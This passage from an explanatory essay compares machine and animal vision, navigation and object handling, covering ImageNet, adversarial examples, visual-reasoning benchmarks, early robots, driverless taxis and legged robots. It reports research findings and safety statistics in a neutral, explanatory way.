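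In more than a third of his mistakes, Karpathy confused very similar categories. Over a hundred of the 1,000 categories were breeds of dog, which most people never learn to tell apart. In about another quarter of his mistakes, he had not realised that the right category was on the list. The contest therefore compared a machine trained on 1.2 million labelled examples with a man who had practised for a few hours, and ordinary eyesight is not much help in telling some of the categories apart.

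Five years later, *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020) made a fairer comparison. Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues trained five people thoroughly and accepted any correct label when a picture showed several things. Only the newest networks equalled the best of the five, and people were still about 4 percentage points ahead on the 590 categories that were objects rather than animals. Even this test covered only naming, and did not measure whether people or networks could tell where an object was, which way it faced or what was behind it.

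### Fooling the winners

While the error rates were falling, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that they could make a network mislabel almost any picture by changing its pixels so slightly that nobody would notice. In the best-known example, published by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues the next year, a network classified a photograph as a panda with 58 per cent confidence. After the change, it classified the photograph as a gibbon with more than 99 per cent confidence.

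Training adjusts the connection strengths to reduce the error, whereas this method leaves them fixed and adjusts each pixel to increase it. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If a unit is connected to all of them with strengths of about 0.01, and the attacker shifts each number by 0.007 in the direction that increases the error, the unit's sum moves by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007, or about 10.5. That may easily be enough to change the answer, although no single change is visible. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues reported in 2018 that altered pictures also misled people who saw them for less than a tenth of a second, but a person who looks properly at the altered picture of a panda still recognises the animal.

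Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When an answer matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96 per cent of the time and a standard ImageNet network did so 22 per cent of the time. Texture works well on ImageNet, where a patch of fur is often enough to identify the animal, and this helps to explain how networks could score so well without seeing objects as people do. When the team retrained the network on pictures repainted in random styles, which made texture useless as a clue, it chose the shape 81 per cent of the time.

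Networks also had trouble with unusual viewpoints. Michael Alcorn and colleagues (2019) rotated computer models of familiar objects and found that a leading network misnamed them in 97 per cent of possible poses. It mistook a school bus on its side for a snowplough. Andrei Barbu and colleagues (2019) built a collection called ObjectNet by having people photograph household objects at odd angles and in the wrong rooms. The accuracy of leading networks fell by 40 to 45 percentage points on these pictures.

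Larger networks and much more varied training pictures have fixed much of this. By 2022 a Google model, CoCa, named 83 per cent of the ObjectNet pictures correctly at its first guess. In 2023 another Google network, with 22 billion parameters, classified pictures whose shape and texture conflicted by their shape 87 per cent of the time. But a network that favours shape over texture may still be poor at recognising objects from shape alone. Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, reports an experiment by Biyu He's group at New York University that separated outline, texture and internal detail. People consistently outperformed more than 200 networks when only the overall shape was available.

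### Basic visual skills in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests mostly examine a different kind of system, the large language model, a network trained on text that now also accepts pictures and answers questions about them. Researchers can therefore test much more than naming objects. Trafton (2025), in *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, used scenes of a few objects on a table and asked, for example, whether one object was to the left of another. Rewording a question without changing its meaning could make the answers worse.

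Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BabyVision*, assembled 388 questions from the kind of puzzle found in children's books and tests of visual development. The questions need hardly any knowledge or reading. Sixteen adults with university degrees answered all of them, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the best of the models:

| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Following one line among several | 100% | 83% |
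| Matching a solid object to its view from one side | 94% | 67% |
| Predicting the result of folding paper | 96% | 50% |
| Finding the way through a maze | 95% | 30% |
| Counting stacked blocks, some hidden | 100% | 21% |
| Finding two identical figures | 80% | 15% |
| All 388 questions | 94.1% | 49.7% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 34.4 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2 per cent. The team also gave 20 of the questions to 80 children from one school. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old, and Gemini 3 Pro was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds. These age comparisons are rough because the children answered so few questions and all came from one school.

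Chen and colleagues think that the models fail because they turn the picture into words too early. In one puzzle, three winding lines connect pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. Gemini described a line's route in steps such as "curves down", switched to another line at a crossing and ended at the wrong bin. Most people could not describe the exact curve of a jigsaw piece in words, but they can see whether it fits. The explanation is plausible, but models that could draw their answers also did badly. On 280 of the questions adapted for drawing, the best image generator got 18 per cent right, and none of the three generators solved a single maze.

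These scores were out of date within months. Kimi (2026), the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, published new BabyVision results in July. Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 90.5 per cent, less than four points below the adults. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.9 per cent and Kimi K3 85.7 per cent.

The July models could write and run Python programs while they worked, which the models in the January test were not set up to do. A program can enlarge part of a picture, compare two figures pixel by pixel or search a maze exhaustively. Kimi gives no BabyVision scores without Python, so these results don't show how much it helped. On ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles, Claude Fable 5 solved 23 per cent of the puzzles at least once in five attempts without Python, and 46 per cent with it. On a test of college-level questions with pictures, Python raised the same model's score by only about five points.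 So BabyVision is nearly solved as a test of what a machine can work out from a picture, but it isn't clear that the machines see lines and shapes as directly as a child does.

The best models still sometimes get simple questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published in late November, contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across groups of four related questions, their average fell to 85.8 per cent. Most of that fall is to be expected, because four independent tries at 97 per cent would all succeed only 88.5 per cent of the time. Visual perception was involved in 73 per cent of all wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped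 much less there than with text. The researchers picked questions partly because a failure would be surprising, so the test cannot show how common such failures are in ordinary use.

On harder visual tests the leading models were still well short of full marks in the autumn of 2026:

- **Floor plans.** Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* gives a model about 20 photographs of the inside of a flat and asks it to draw the floor plan. On a scale where random drawings score 0 and perfect ones 1, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, exactly the same as the human comparison.
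- **Scientific images.** In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), the same model answered 103 of 161 questions correctly on all three attempts, or 64 per cent. Looking harder did not reliably help. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored only one point more.
- **Intuitive visual reasoning.** Scale Labs lists Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4 per cent and GPT-6 Astra at 53.6 per cent on Humanity's Sixth Sense, which uses both pictures and video.

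Only the floor-plan test has a human score for comparison, and the best model has matched it. The other tests have no human score, so a result of 55 or 64 per cent may show a gap in machine vision or just that the test is difficult.

### Machine vision and animal vision

Animals can sort photographs too. Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland (1964) trained pigeons to peck when a slide showed a human being. The pigeons succeeded with hundreds of different slides, in which people could be large or small, clothed or naked, and partly hidden. Two years later, Papert's group was hoping to recognise cylinders against a plain background. Machines could not reliably sort varied photographs until the 2010s, about half a century after the pigeons.

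Neural networks are now better than pigeons, and usually better than people, at naming what is in a clear photograph, especially when the categories are numerous and similar. By 2018 the best face-recognition networks were about as accurate as professional forensic examiners at judging whether two photographs showed the same person.

Artificial neural networks may also recognise objects in partly the same way as animal brains. Daniel Yamins and colleagues (2014) found that the better a network was at recognising objects, the better its units predicted the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of macaques, although the best network accounted for only about half of the variation. Rishi Rajalingham and colleagues (2018) compared networks with five macaques and more than a thousand people on 2,400 pictures. All three tended to confuse the same kinds of object, but the networks often got different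 pictures wrong from the ones that both monkeys and people found difficult.

Judging by He's evidence, image networks are still poor at recognising outlines without texture or detail. Language models with vision have caught up on many puzzles about lines, blocks and hidden parts, though mostly with the help of programs and extra time. Simon Thorpe and colleagues (1996) showed people photographs for a fiftieth of a second each and asked whether they contained an animal. People were right 94 per cent of the time, and their brain activity differed between pictures with and without animals within about 150 milliseconds. A child can recognise objects quickly and also answer BabyVision's questions. Specialised networks can label objects at the speed Thorpe measured or faster but cannot answer those questions, and the models that can answer them may take minutes.

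Almost all of these tests also give the machine a finished picture to study. An animal has to decide where to look, and its view changes whenever it moves. A frog cannot catch a fly just by identifying it, because it also has to find the fly against moving leaves, judge its distance and strike before it escapes.

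## Finding a way through the world, from the Stanford Cart to driverless taxis

A desert ant of the genus *Cataglyphis* can wander for several hundred metres in search of dead insects and then run almost straight back to a nest entrance that it cannot see. Its brain has fewer than a million neurons. The ant takes its direction mainly from the pattern of polarised light in the sky, and it measures distance by something like counting steps. Matthias Wittlinger and colleagues (2006) showed how it measures distance by gluing stilts to the legs of ants that had walked 10 metres from the nest to a feeder. On the way home these ants ran about 15 metres before they started looking for the entrance, while ants with shortened legs ran less than 6 metres.

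A robot that has to get somewhere faces the same problems as the ant. It has to work out roughly where it is, detect obstacles and choose a route.

### The Stanford Cart

The Stanford Cart looked like a card table on wheels with a television camera on top. Stanford engineers built it in the early 1960s to study how to drive a lunar rover from Earth, and Moravec later turned it into a robot. Moravec (1983), in *The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover*, describes the program that drove it by radio from a large shared computer:

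1. The camera slid along a 52-centimetre track and took nine pictures, 6.5 centimetres apart.
2. The program picked out about 30 distinctive spots, such as corners, in the middle picture and searched for each of them in the other eight.
3. It worked out how far away each spot was from how much the spot shifted between pictures.
4. It compared these positions with the ones from the previous stop to find out how far the Cart had really moved, because the motors were accurate only to about 20 per cent.
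5. It treated the obstacles as circles on the floor and looked for the shortest path between them.
6. It drove the Cart a metre or less along this path, stopped, and began again.

The third step works because near things shift more than distant ones. The Cart's pictures were roughly 250 pixels wide and covered 60 degrees, so between pictures taken at opposite ends of the track, an object 5 metres away shifted by about 23 pixels and one 20 metres away by about 6. An error of one pixel changes the estimate for the nearer object by only about 20 centimetres, but it could put the farther one anywhere between 17 and 24 metres away.

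Wrong matches were a bigger danger than small errors. Nine pictures make 36 pairs, and each pair gives its own estimate of the distance. Correct matches give similar estimates while wrong ones give scattered estimates, so two or three correct matches out of eight were usually enough.

Each move took 10 to 15 minutes. In a 15-minute move, the program spent about five minutes taking pictures, because the electronics spoiled so many that it took 30 for every one it needed, or 270 per move, and averaged those that agreed. It then spent about five minutes finding and matching the spots, and another five updating the map, planning the path and drawing diagrams for the researchers.

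Moravec later wrote that the Cart took five hours to cover 30 metres, but his reports from the time give about 20 metres. The five hours somewhat overstate how hard the problem was, because poor electronics accounted for a third of that time. By 1984 a successor called Neptune could cross a room in under an hour, according to *Robots That Rove*, whereas an ant would need less than a minute.

The Cart was also unreliable, and we can learn more about vision from its errors than from its speed. Moravec (1980), in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, reports three long runs and two short failures. Indoors, the Cart steered round a chair and two cardboard obstacles almost perfectly. Outdoors, it misjudged its own movements, so its map showed the same obstacles in two places and blocked a path that was clear. Shadows moved by up to half a metre while the program was computing,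 and it often chose their sharp edges as points to track. The Cart then ran into a cardboard rock. The program always detected chairs, but it missed plain white cardboard shapes about half the time because they had no detail for it to match.

Shakey, a robot at the nearby research institute SRI from 1966 to 1972, could plan to push a ramp against a platform and drive up it to reach a block. But it worked only in rooms with large, plain objects of the kind that the Cart tended to miss. According to *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), it probably travelled less than a kilometre in total.

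### Brooks's robot insects

Brooks thought that robots like these were slow because they tried to build a complete model of their surroundings before acting. In the mid-1980s he began building robots that reacted directly to what they sensed. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argued that "the world is its own best model", since it is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot only has to sense it often enough.

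His design, the subsumption architecture, consists of layers that each connect sensors to motors. In his first robot, Allen, the bottom layer avoided obstacles. It treated every sonar echo as a push away from the object, whose strength fell with the square of the distance. If a wall was 1 metre ahead and a chair was 2 metres to the left, the wall pushed Allen backwards with a strength of 1 and the chair pushed it to the right with a strength of ¼, so Allen moved back and slightly to the right. A second layer added a push in a random direction, which changed about every ten seconds. A third picked out distant places and steered the robot towards them. The upper layers could override the lower ones, but the robot kept avoiding obstacles whatever the upper layers were doing.

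This took little computing. Two toy cars called Tom and Jerry avoided obstacles, wandered and chased moving things, and the whole program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. Herbert, a larger robot, wandered into offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. The part of the program that found a can only lined the robot up with it and sent no signal to the arm, which started to search when the wheels stopped turning. The fingers closed whenever something came between them, so a person could also hand Herbert a can. Genghis, a six-legged robot, walked over rough ground.

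The approach was good at keeping a robot moving safely but less useful when the robot had to reach a place it could not see. Another of the robots, Toto, learned a map in which each landmark had its own small piece of program linked to its neighbours, so Brooks did not reject all internal models. But he listed as unsolved the problems of making more than about a dozen behaviours work together, combining information from several senses, and building the behaviours automatically instead of by hand. A decade later, in *The relationship between matter and life*, Brooks (2001) counted the Sojourner rover as perhaps the approach's greatest success. Sojourner found its own way on Mars in the last phase of its 1997 mission. He also admitted that models of living systems "never work as well as biology".

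The approach reached millions of homes in the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner launched in 2002. Jones (2020), one of its inventors, explains in *Don't Fear the Robot* that its two basic behaviours were to drive forward and, after a bump, to turn away from the side that was hit. A system for locating the robot would have added more than $1,000 to the cost. Random wandering eventually covers a floor, and bumping into a chair leg does no harm, but wandering and collisions would be unacceptable in a delivery robot, let alone a car.

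So researchers returned to maps, helped by faster computers and laser sensors. Moravec recalled that by the mid-1990s the best experimental robots could map office corridors and sometimes went for days without getting lost. By 2014 three robots at Carnegie Mellon had together driven 1,000 kilometres through the university's buildings. According to *AMRs Way Back in 2020*, an account by the company Robust AI, commercial mobile robots could by then build a map of a new space as they moved through it. They estimated the map and their own position together, which the Cart had failed to do outdoors.

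### ALVINN

Engineers had written the rules for both the Cart and Allen by hand. In 1989, Pomerleau's *ALVINN* described a neural network that learned to steer a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon.

The network had 1,217 inputs: 960 from a camera picture of 30 × 32 points, 256 from a laser range finder, and one that indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous picture. All the inputs fed 29 intermediate units, which fed 46 output units, making about 36,600 connections. Forty-five of the outputs stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, and the van followed the most active one. The last output indicated the brightness of the road for use with the next picture.

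Collecting enough photographs of real roads would have been difficult, so Pomerleau wrote a program that drew 1,200 artificial ones, each labelled with the correct steering direction. He trained the network on the whole set 40 times using backpropagation, which took about half an hour. The network then chose a direction within two units of the correct one for about 90 per cent of new artificial pictures. It drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunshine, at half a metre per second.

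A hand-written program drove the same path twice as fast, but on a faster computer and after many months of development. The network was therefore more impressive for how quickly it learned than for how well it drove. At a fork, its output could favour both roads at once and swing between them. The laser contributed almost nothing, since the van drove just as well when the network received a constant picture of empty space in place of the laser's readings. ALVINN could follow a road but had no information about where it led. A later version with only five intermediate units learned from a person's driving and reached 20 miles per hour.

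In 1995 Pomerleau and Todd Jochem crossed the United States in a car steered by a successor program, while they worked the accelerator and the brake. The program steered for 98 per cent of the roughly 2,850 miles, and the men steered for the other 57 or so. Brooks described the trip as having no human control for 98 per cent of the way, but that figure applies only to steering.

### The DARPA races

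DARPA, the US military's research agency, held three races to speed up work on driverless vehicles. Nobody was allowed to drive the vehicles or steer them by remote control.

| Race | Course | Started | Finished | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | 0 | Sandstorm (Carnegie Mellon): about 7 miles |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5 | Stanley (Stanford): 6 hours 54 minutes |
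| November 2007 | About 60 miles of streets on a former air base | 11 | 6 | Boss (Carnegie Mellon): 4 hours 10 minutes |

In 2004 Sandstorm got stuck on the edge of a hairpin bend. In the next race, 19 months later, 22 of the 23 vehicles got further than Sandstorm had.

Sebastian Thrun and colleagues (2006) described how Stanley won. Its roof lasers could reliably find obstacles only up to about 22 metres away, which limited it to 25 miles per hour. A camera had a longer range but could not measure height. So the program recorded the colours of ground the lasers had just found to be flat, and looked for the same colours further ahead. If the road looked clear well beyond the range of the lasers, Stanley could speed up. The lasers kept providing new examples of flat ground, so the program could keep learning as the desert changed from pale dust to dark gravel.

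Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a file of nearly 3,000 satellite-navigation points with the width of the route and the speed limits, so none of the cars had to find the way. The 2007 race was harder in this respect, because the cars had to choose routes through a network of streets. They also had to give way at junctions, park, and share the streets with each other and with about 50 cars driven by professionals. There were no pedestrians or traffic lights, but two of the robots still collided at low speed.

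### Driverless taxis

Google hired several engineers from the races and started its own project in 2009. By November 2014 its cars had driven more than 700,000 miles, with people at the wheel in case something went wrong. In October 2020, 13 years after the 2007 race, Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix.

Growth was much faster after that. Waymo reported about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. It planned to open in more than 20 further cities, including London and Tokyo. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go provided 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, or about 240,000 a week.

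The most detailed peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers comes from Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They used the reports that companies must send to the US road-safety regulator to count crashes over the 56.7 million miles Waymo's cars drove with no one at the wheel up to January 2025. For human drivers, they used police records from the same areas, limited to similar vehicles and roads. They also adjusted for where in each city the taxis drove and for injuries not reported to the police. The comparison included crashes regardless of who was to blame.

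Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. They had 96 per cent fewer collisions with other vehicles at junctions in which any injury was reported, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 87 to 99 per cent. None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common.

The researchers worked for Waymo, so their findings call for some caution, although both the crash reports and the mileage are public. Insurance claims support the same conclusion. Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, found nine claims for property damage and two for injury in 25.3 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas would have had about 78 and 26 over that distance. The reductions were only slightly smaller in a comparison with people driving recent cars with modern safety equipment, so new cars explain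 little of the difference.

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. That average is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to allow the taxis, but beating it does not show that a machine drives better than a careful person. Deaths are also too rare to show firmly whether the taxis are less deadly than human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016), of the research institute RAND, used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of no deaths in N million miles is e^(−0.0109N), which falls below 5 per cent only at about 275 million miles. Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles by September 2025 and had already been involved in fatal crashes. In one, in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo.

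The remaining failures often involve situations that most drivers would understand at once:

- **A person under the car.** In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors gave up the taxi business in December 2024.
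- **School buses.** By late November 2025, officials in Austin had counted at least 19 cases that school year of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. Some happened after Waymo had changed its software to prevent them. In December it recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars.
- **A power cut.** When much of San Francisco lost electricity on 20 December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the street. They could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm this, and so many asked at once that they had to wait.

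### How much help the taxis get

The taxis have several aids that the ant lacks. Waymo's cars carry detailed maps of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights, and work out where they are by comparing these maps with what their sensors detect. A spinning laser sensor can measure about a million distances a second, whereas the Cart took ten minutes to measure about 30. Waymo also chooses where the cars operate, and did not offer the public rides on freeways until November 2025.

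Remote workers answer queries that the cars send and can suggest a path, but they do not normally steer. In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That is too few for them to be doing most of the driving. But, as the power cut showed, the service still depends on them when something unusual happens to many cars at once.

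Nobody seems to have published a test that removes these aids one at a time, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. The closest comparison is Tesla's taxi service, which uses cameras without lasers and relies less on detailed maps. It opened in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in every car, and Tesla began removing the employees from some cars only in January 2026. This suggests that lasers and maps made driverless service possible several years earlier, though Tesla also started later and had less experience running taxis.

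Some of these aids are less unfair than they look, because ants also learn landmarks around the nest, keep to familiar ground and have an evolved compass. But an ant learns its surroundings by itself in a few trips, while a taxi company surveys a city before it opens there. Indoor robots that make their own maps are closer to the ant in this respect, although they work on flat floors and have walls to measure with a laser.

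The safety standards are also very different. Moravec pointed out that insects routinely take lethal risks. A desert ant survives about six days on average once it starts to forage, and the colony replaces it. No city would license taxis that were destroyed at that rate. However, an ant that meets an unfamiliar obstacle has to climb over it or go round it without help.

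## Walking and handling objects

Robots have improved much faster at walking and running than at handling objects. In April 2026 a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon faster than the human world record, but six months later no robot could reliably do a load of laundry from start to finish.

### The falls of 2015

DARPA, the agency behind the desert races, held the finals of its Robotics Challenge in Pomona, California, in June 2015. The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 prompted the contest because radiation had kept workers out of buildings where they needed to open valves. Each robot had an hour to drive a vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, get past rubble and climb a few stairs. Human operators guided the robots over a radio link that DARPA deliberately made unreliable.

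Three of the 23 robots finished all eight tasks. The fastest, from the South Korean university KAIST, took 44 minutes and 28 seconds, and it avoided much of the balancing by kneeling and rolling on wheels in its legs. Many of the others fell, some while getting out of the vehicle and some while reaching for the door, and videos of the falls became better known than the results.

A standing robot is unstable in the same way as a broom balanced on a palm. Engineers often simplified it to a single mass at a fixed height h on a weightless leg, a model called the linear inverted pendulum. If the mass is a distance x in front of the point where the foot presses on the ground, it accelerates forwards at

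(g/h) x

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. So the further the mass leans, the faster it falls. With h at 0.9 metres, a mass that starts at rest 1 centimetre off balance is nearly 3 centimetres off after half a second and 14 after a full second. The robot has to shift its weight or take a step before then. In 2015 most programs calculated these corrections from equations written by hand, which worked as long as the ground and the robot behaved as the equations assumed.

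### Training a controller in simulation

Roboticists now usually train a neural network to control the legs. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score:

1. A simulator calculates how a body with the robot's joints, motors and weight would move, and runs thousands of copies of the robot at once.
2. Many times a second, the network takes in the joint angles, tilt and speed of each copy and produces a target angle for every joint.
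3. A formula gives points for moving at the requested speed and deducts points for jerky movements and wasted energy. A fall ends the attempt.
4. The program varies the targets slightly at random, and adjusts the network's parameters to make the variations that scored well more likely.

Suppose the network outputs a knee bend of 20 degrees after a stumble. The program tries 17 degrees in one copy and 23 in another. If the second copy stays up and the first falls, the network will output slightly more than 20 degrees in similar positions afterward.

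A real robot could not practise like this, because it would break long before it learned to walk. In simulation, a fall does no damage and practice is fast. Nikita Rudin and colleagues (2021) used thousands of simulated copies of a four-legged robot, all running on a single graphics card, to train it to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on uneven ground in 20 minutes.

No simulator is exactly right. A network trained in one simulated world may depend on that world's exact friction, so that the robot slips on a real floor. The usual remedy is to randomise the physics. Each simulated copy of the robot gets a slightly different friction, weight, motor strength and delay between command and movement, and the program shoves some of them. A network that works in all these simulated worlds will probably work in the real one too, if the real one falls within their range.

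Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, used this method for the balance controller of its latest model. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the controller trained in more than 200,000 simulated worlds at once and learned from over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement. Even at real-time speed, that many worlds would give the network more than two days of practice every second. The controller replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

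Better motors also mattered. Sangbae Kim of MIT developed electric motors that give way slightly under a sudden load, whereas conventional motors resist it. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), Kim recalls that people had tried reinforcement learning on legged robots before, but with conventional motors "the robot just breaks" whenever it makes a mistake.

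### Races and staircases

In 2022 Cassie, a pair of robot legs from Oregon State University, ran 100 metres in 24.73 seconds after about a year's worth of simulated practice. In 2026 the humanoid Tiangong Ultra ran the same distance in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record.

Progress over long distances was even faster. In April 2025, 21 humanoid robots started a half-marathon in Beijing and only six finished. Tiangong Ultra won in 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. It followed a man wearing a signalling device, fell once and had its battery changed three times. A year later, a robot that navigated on its own won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, averaging about 25 kilometres an hour. It was more than three times as fast as the 2025 winner and nearly seven minutes faster than the human record of 57:20.

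A road race tests balance, motors and batteries on a smooth surface, where a runner rarely has to look for a foothold. Quanta Magazine asked two engineers whether their companies' best humanoids could manage any staircase or doorway. "Not reliably," said Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics. Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, didn't think the problem was "totally solved" either. The journalist concluded that robots could probably manage particular stairs and doors, but not all of them. So humanoids now run better than people under good conditions, but they are still less dependable at walking around an unfamiliar building.

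Opening a door is also partly a handling problem. The robot has to grip a handle it may not have seen before, turn it and pull, while the door's resistance upsets the robot's balance.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) shows the contrast between walking and handling objects. In November, the company let language models control a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice attempts at each task, could keep any notes and programs it wrote, and then made ten scored attempts in new rooms. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time. But only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts overall and played the toy piano perfectly.

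### Why handling is harder to simulate

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, attributes the difference mainly to the larger margin of error in moving around. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

Once the hand touches the glass, force matters as well as position. If two fingers hold a glass of mass m from opposite sides, each has to press with a force of at least

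mg / 2μ

where μ is the coefficient of friction, a measure of how well the surfaces grip each other. For a 300-gram glass with μ at 0.5, that is about 3 newtons, roughly the weight of the glass. If the glass is wet and μ is only 0.1, each finger has to press five times as hard. The two glasses may look the same to a camera.

This also makes randomised physics less useful for handling objects than for walking. A walking robot can often learn one cautious gait that is safe on many floors. No single grip is as widely safe, because a grip firm enough to hold a wet glass would crush a paper cup.

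Soft objects add a further difficulty because they change shape. Six numbers describe where a rigid block is and which way it faces. A simulator that treats a towel as a grid of 50 × 50 points needs 7,500 numbers, three for each point. When a robot lifts one corner, the rest of the towel moves, and the simulator also has to work out how the layers rub, stretch and catch on each other.

People rely heavily on touch when they handle objects. When something starts to slip between a person's fingers, the grip tightens within about a tenth of a second, before the person decides to act. Most robots have little or no sense of touch in their hands, and the recordings they learn from don't usually include forces. Robots often compensate by moving slowly. Pulkit Agrawal of MIT compared this to pushing a chair with a car, which is possible if the driver goes slowly enough for the car's position to determine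 the chair's. This is partly why Boston Dynamics' Atlas moves quickly when it touches only the floor and very slowly when it picks up car parts.

It is unclear, though, how much robots need a sense of touch. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who wrote a list of challenges for humanoids, had expected that turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require it. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, he says that the company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone, after training on more demonstrations. But the survey for Epoch AI reports that the robot was about five times slower than a person at turning the key, and that the company did not show it opening any other lock.

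Training in simulation can work for robot hands when the object is rigid and always the same. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, using about 13,000 years of simulated practice with randomised physics, all of it on the cube. An ordinary program worked out the moves. The hand solved about 60 per cent of moderately scrambled cubes and 20 per cent of the hardest ones, a remarkable result for a robot hand.

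For most other objects, robots learn from recordings of real movements, which are scarce. Usually, a person operates the robot by remote control hundreds of times for each task. Google DeepMind recorded 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot to lace a shoe that lay neatly in front of it, and the robot succeeded 70 per cent of the time. With 3,000 demonstrations for shoes in messier positions, it succeeded 40 per cent of the time. The Open X-Embodiment project has pooled more than a million movement sequences from 22 types of robot, according to The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026). But robots with different hands and joints cannot simply copy each other's movements, and the collection is small compared with the trillions of words used to train language models.

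### From a picture and an instruction to a movement

Most of the best systems for handling objects are now vision-language-action models. These are neural networks that take in camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and produce movements of the robot. Google DeepMind introduced them in 2023. They work roughly as follows:

1. The network cuts each camera image into small squares and turns every square into a list of numbers. It turns each piece of the instruction into a list of numbers too.
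2. A large network combines these lists, so that the word "cup" makes the squares that show a cup count for more. Many companies start with a network that has already learned from pictures and text on the web, and so already links the word to the object.
3. The last part of the network produces the next movement, such as how far to shift and turn the hand and how wide to open the fingers.
4. The robot moves, the cameras take new pictures, and the process repeats.

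Google DeepMind's RT-2 produced movements the way a language model produces words. It divided the range of each part of a movement into 256 steps and chose one. If the hand can move up to 5 centimetres left or right, for example, each step is about 0.4 millimetres.

A large network may run too slowly to control a moving hand. Figure's Helix therefore has two parts. The slower part interprets the scene and the instruction, then passes a summary to a small, fast part that adjusts the movements 200 times a second. In Helix 02, the balance controller trained in simulation runs underneath both parts.

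The network learns mostly by imitating human demonstrators, much as a later version of ALVINN learned to steer from a person's driving. One weakness is that good demonstrators rarely drop things, so the network gets few examples of how to recover. Another is that it mainly learns which positions to move to. Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, said her team had been surprised by how much a robot can do this way, but that people opening a bottle feel the forces working against them.

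Roboticists disagree about whether more data will be enough. Russ Tedrake of MIT favours collecting far more data and training larger models. Frank Park, who wrote a standard robotics textbook, thinks the design is "all wrong" because it does not build in force and acceleration from the start.

Adding a more intelligent supervisor does not yet help robots much. Anthropic found that a robot's vision-language-action model usually did better alone than when a language model supervised it, although with the best supervisors it did almost as well. They did help with tasks that the robot's model could not do at all by itself.

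### Which tasks robots could do in early 2026

Rivière and Denain published their survey in February 2026. For each task, they picked the best robot of any shape and looked at how often it succeeded, how fast it was, and whether it had been shown to work with new objects or in new places.

| Task | Reliability | Speed against a person | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Over 99% | Close to human | Thousands of kinds of item, in a warehouse arranged for the robot |
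| Sorting parcels on a conveyor belt | About 95% in a one-hour video | About 4 times slower | Not shown |
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Nobody has tried the whole task | 27 seconds per plug in an easier test | Not shown |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Only fragments of the task | Not known | Not shown |
| Folding laundry | 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items such as jeans | About 5 times slower for towels, 10 or more for jeans | New homes and new garments |
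| Tidying a bedroom | Often fails at the first try | Slow; companies speed up videos by as much as 10 times | New homes and new objects |

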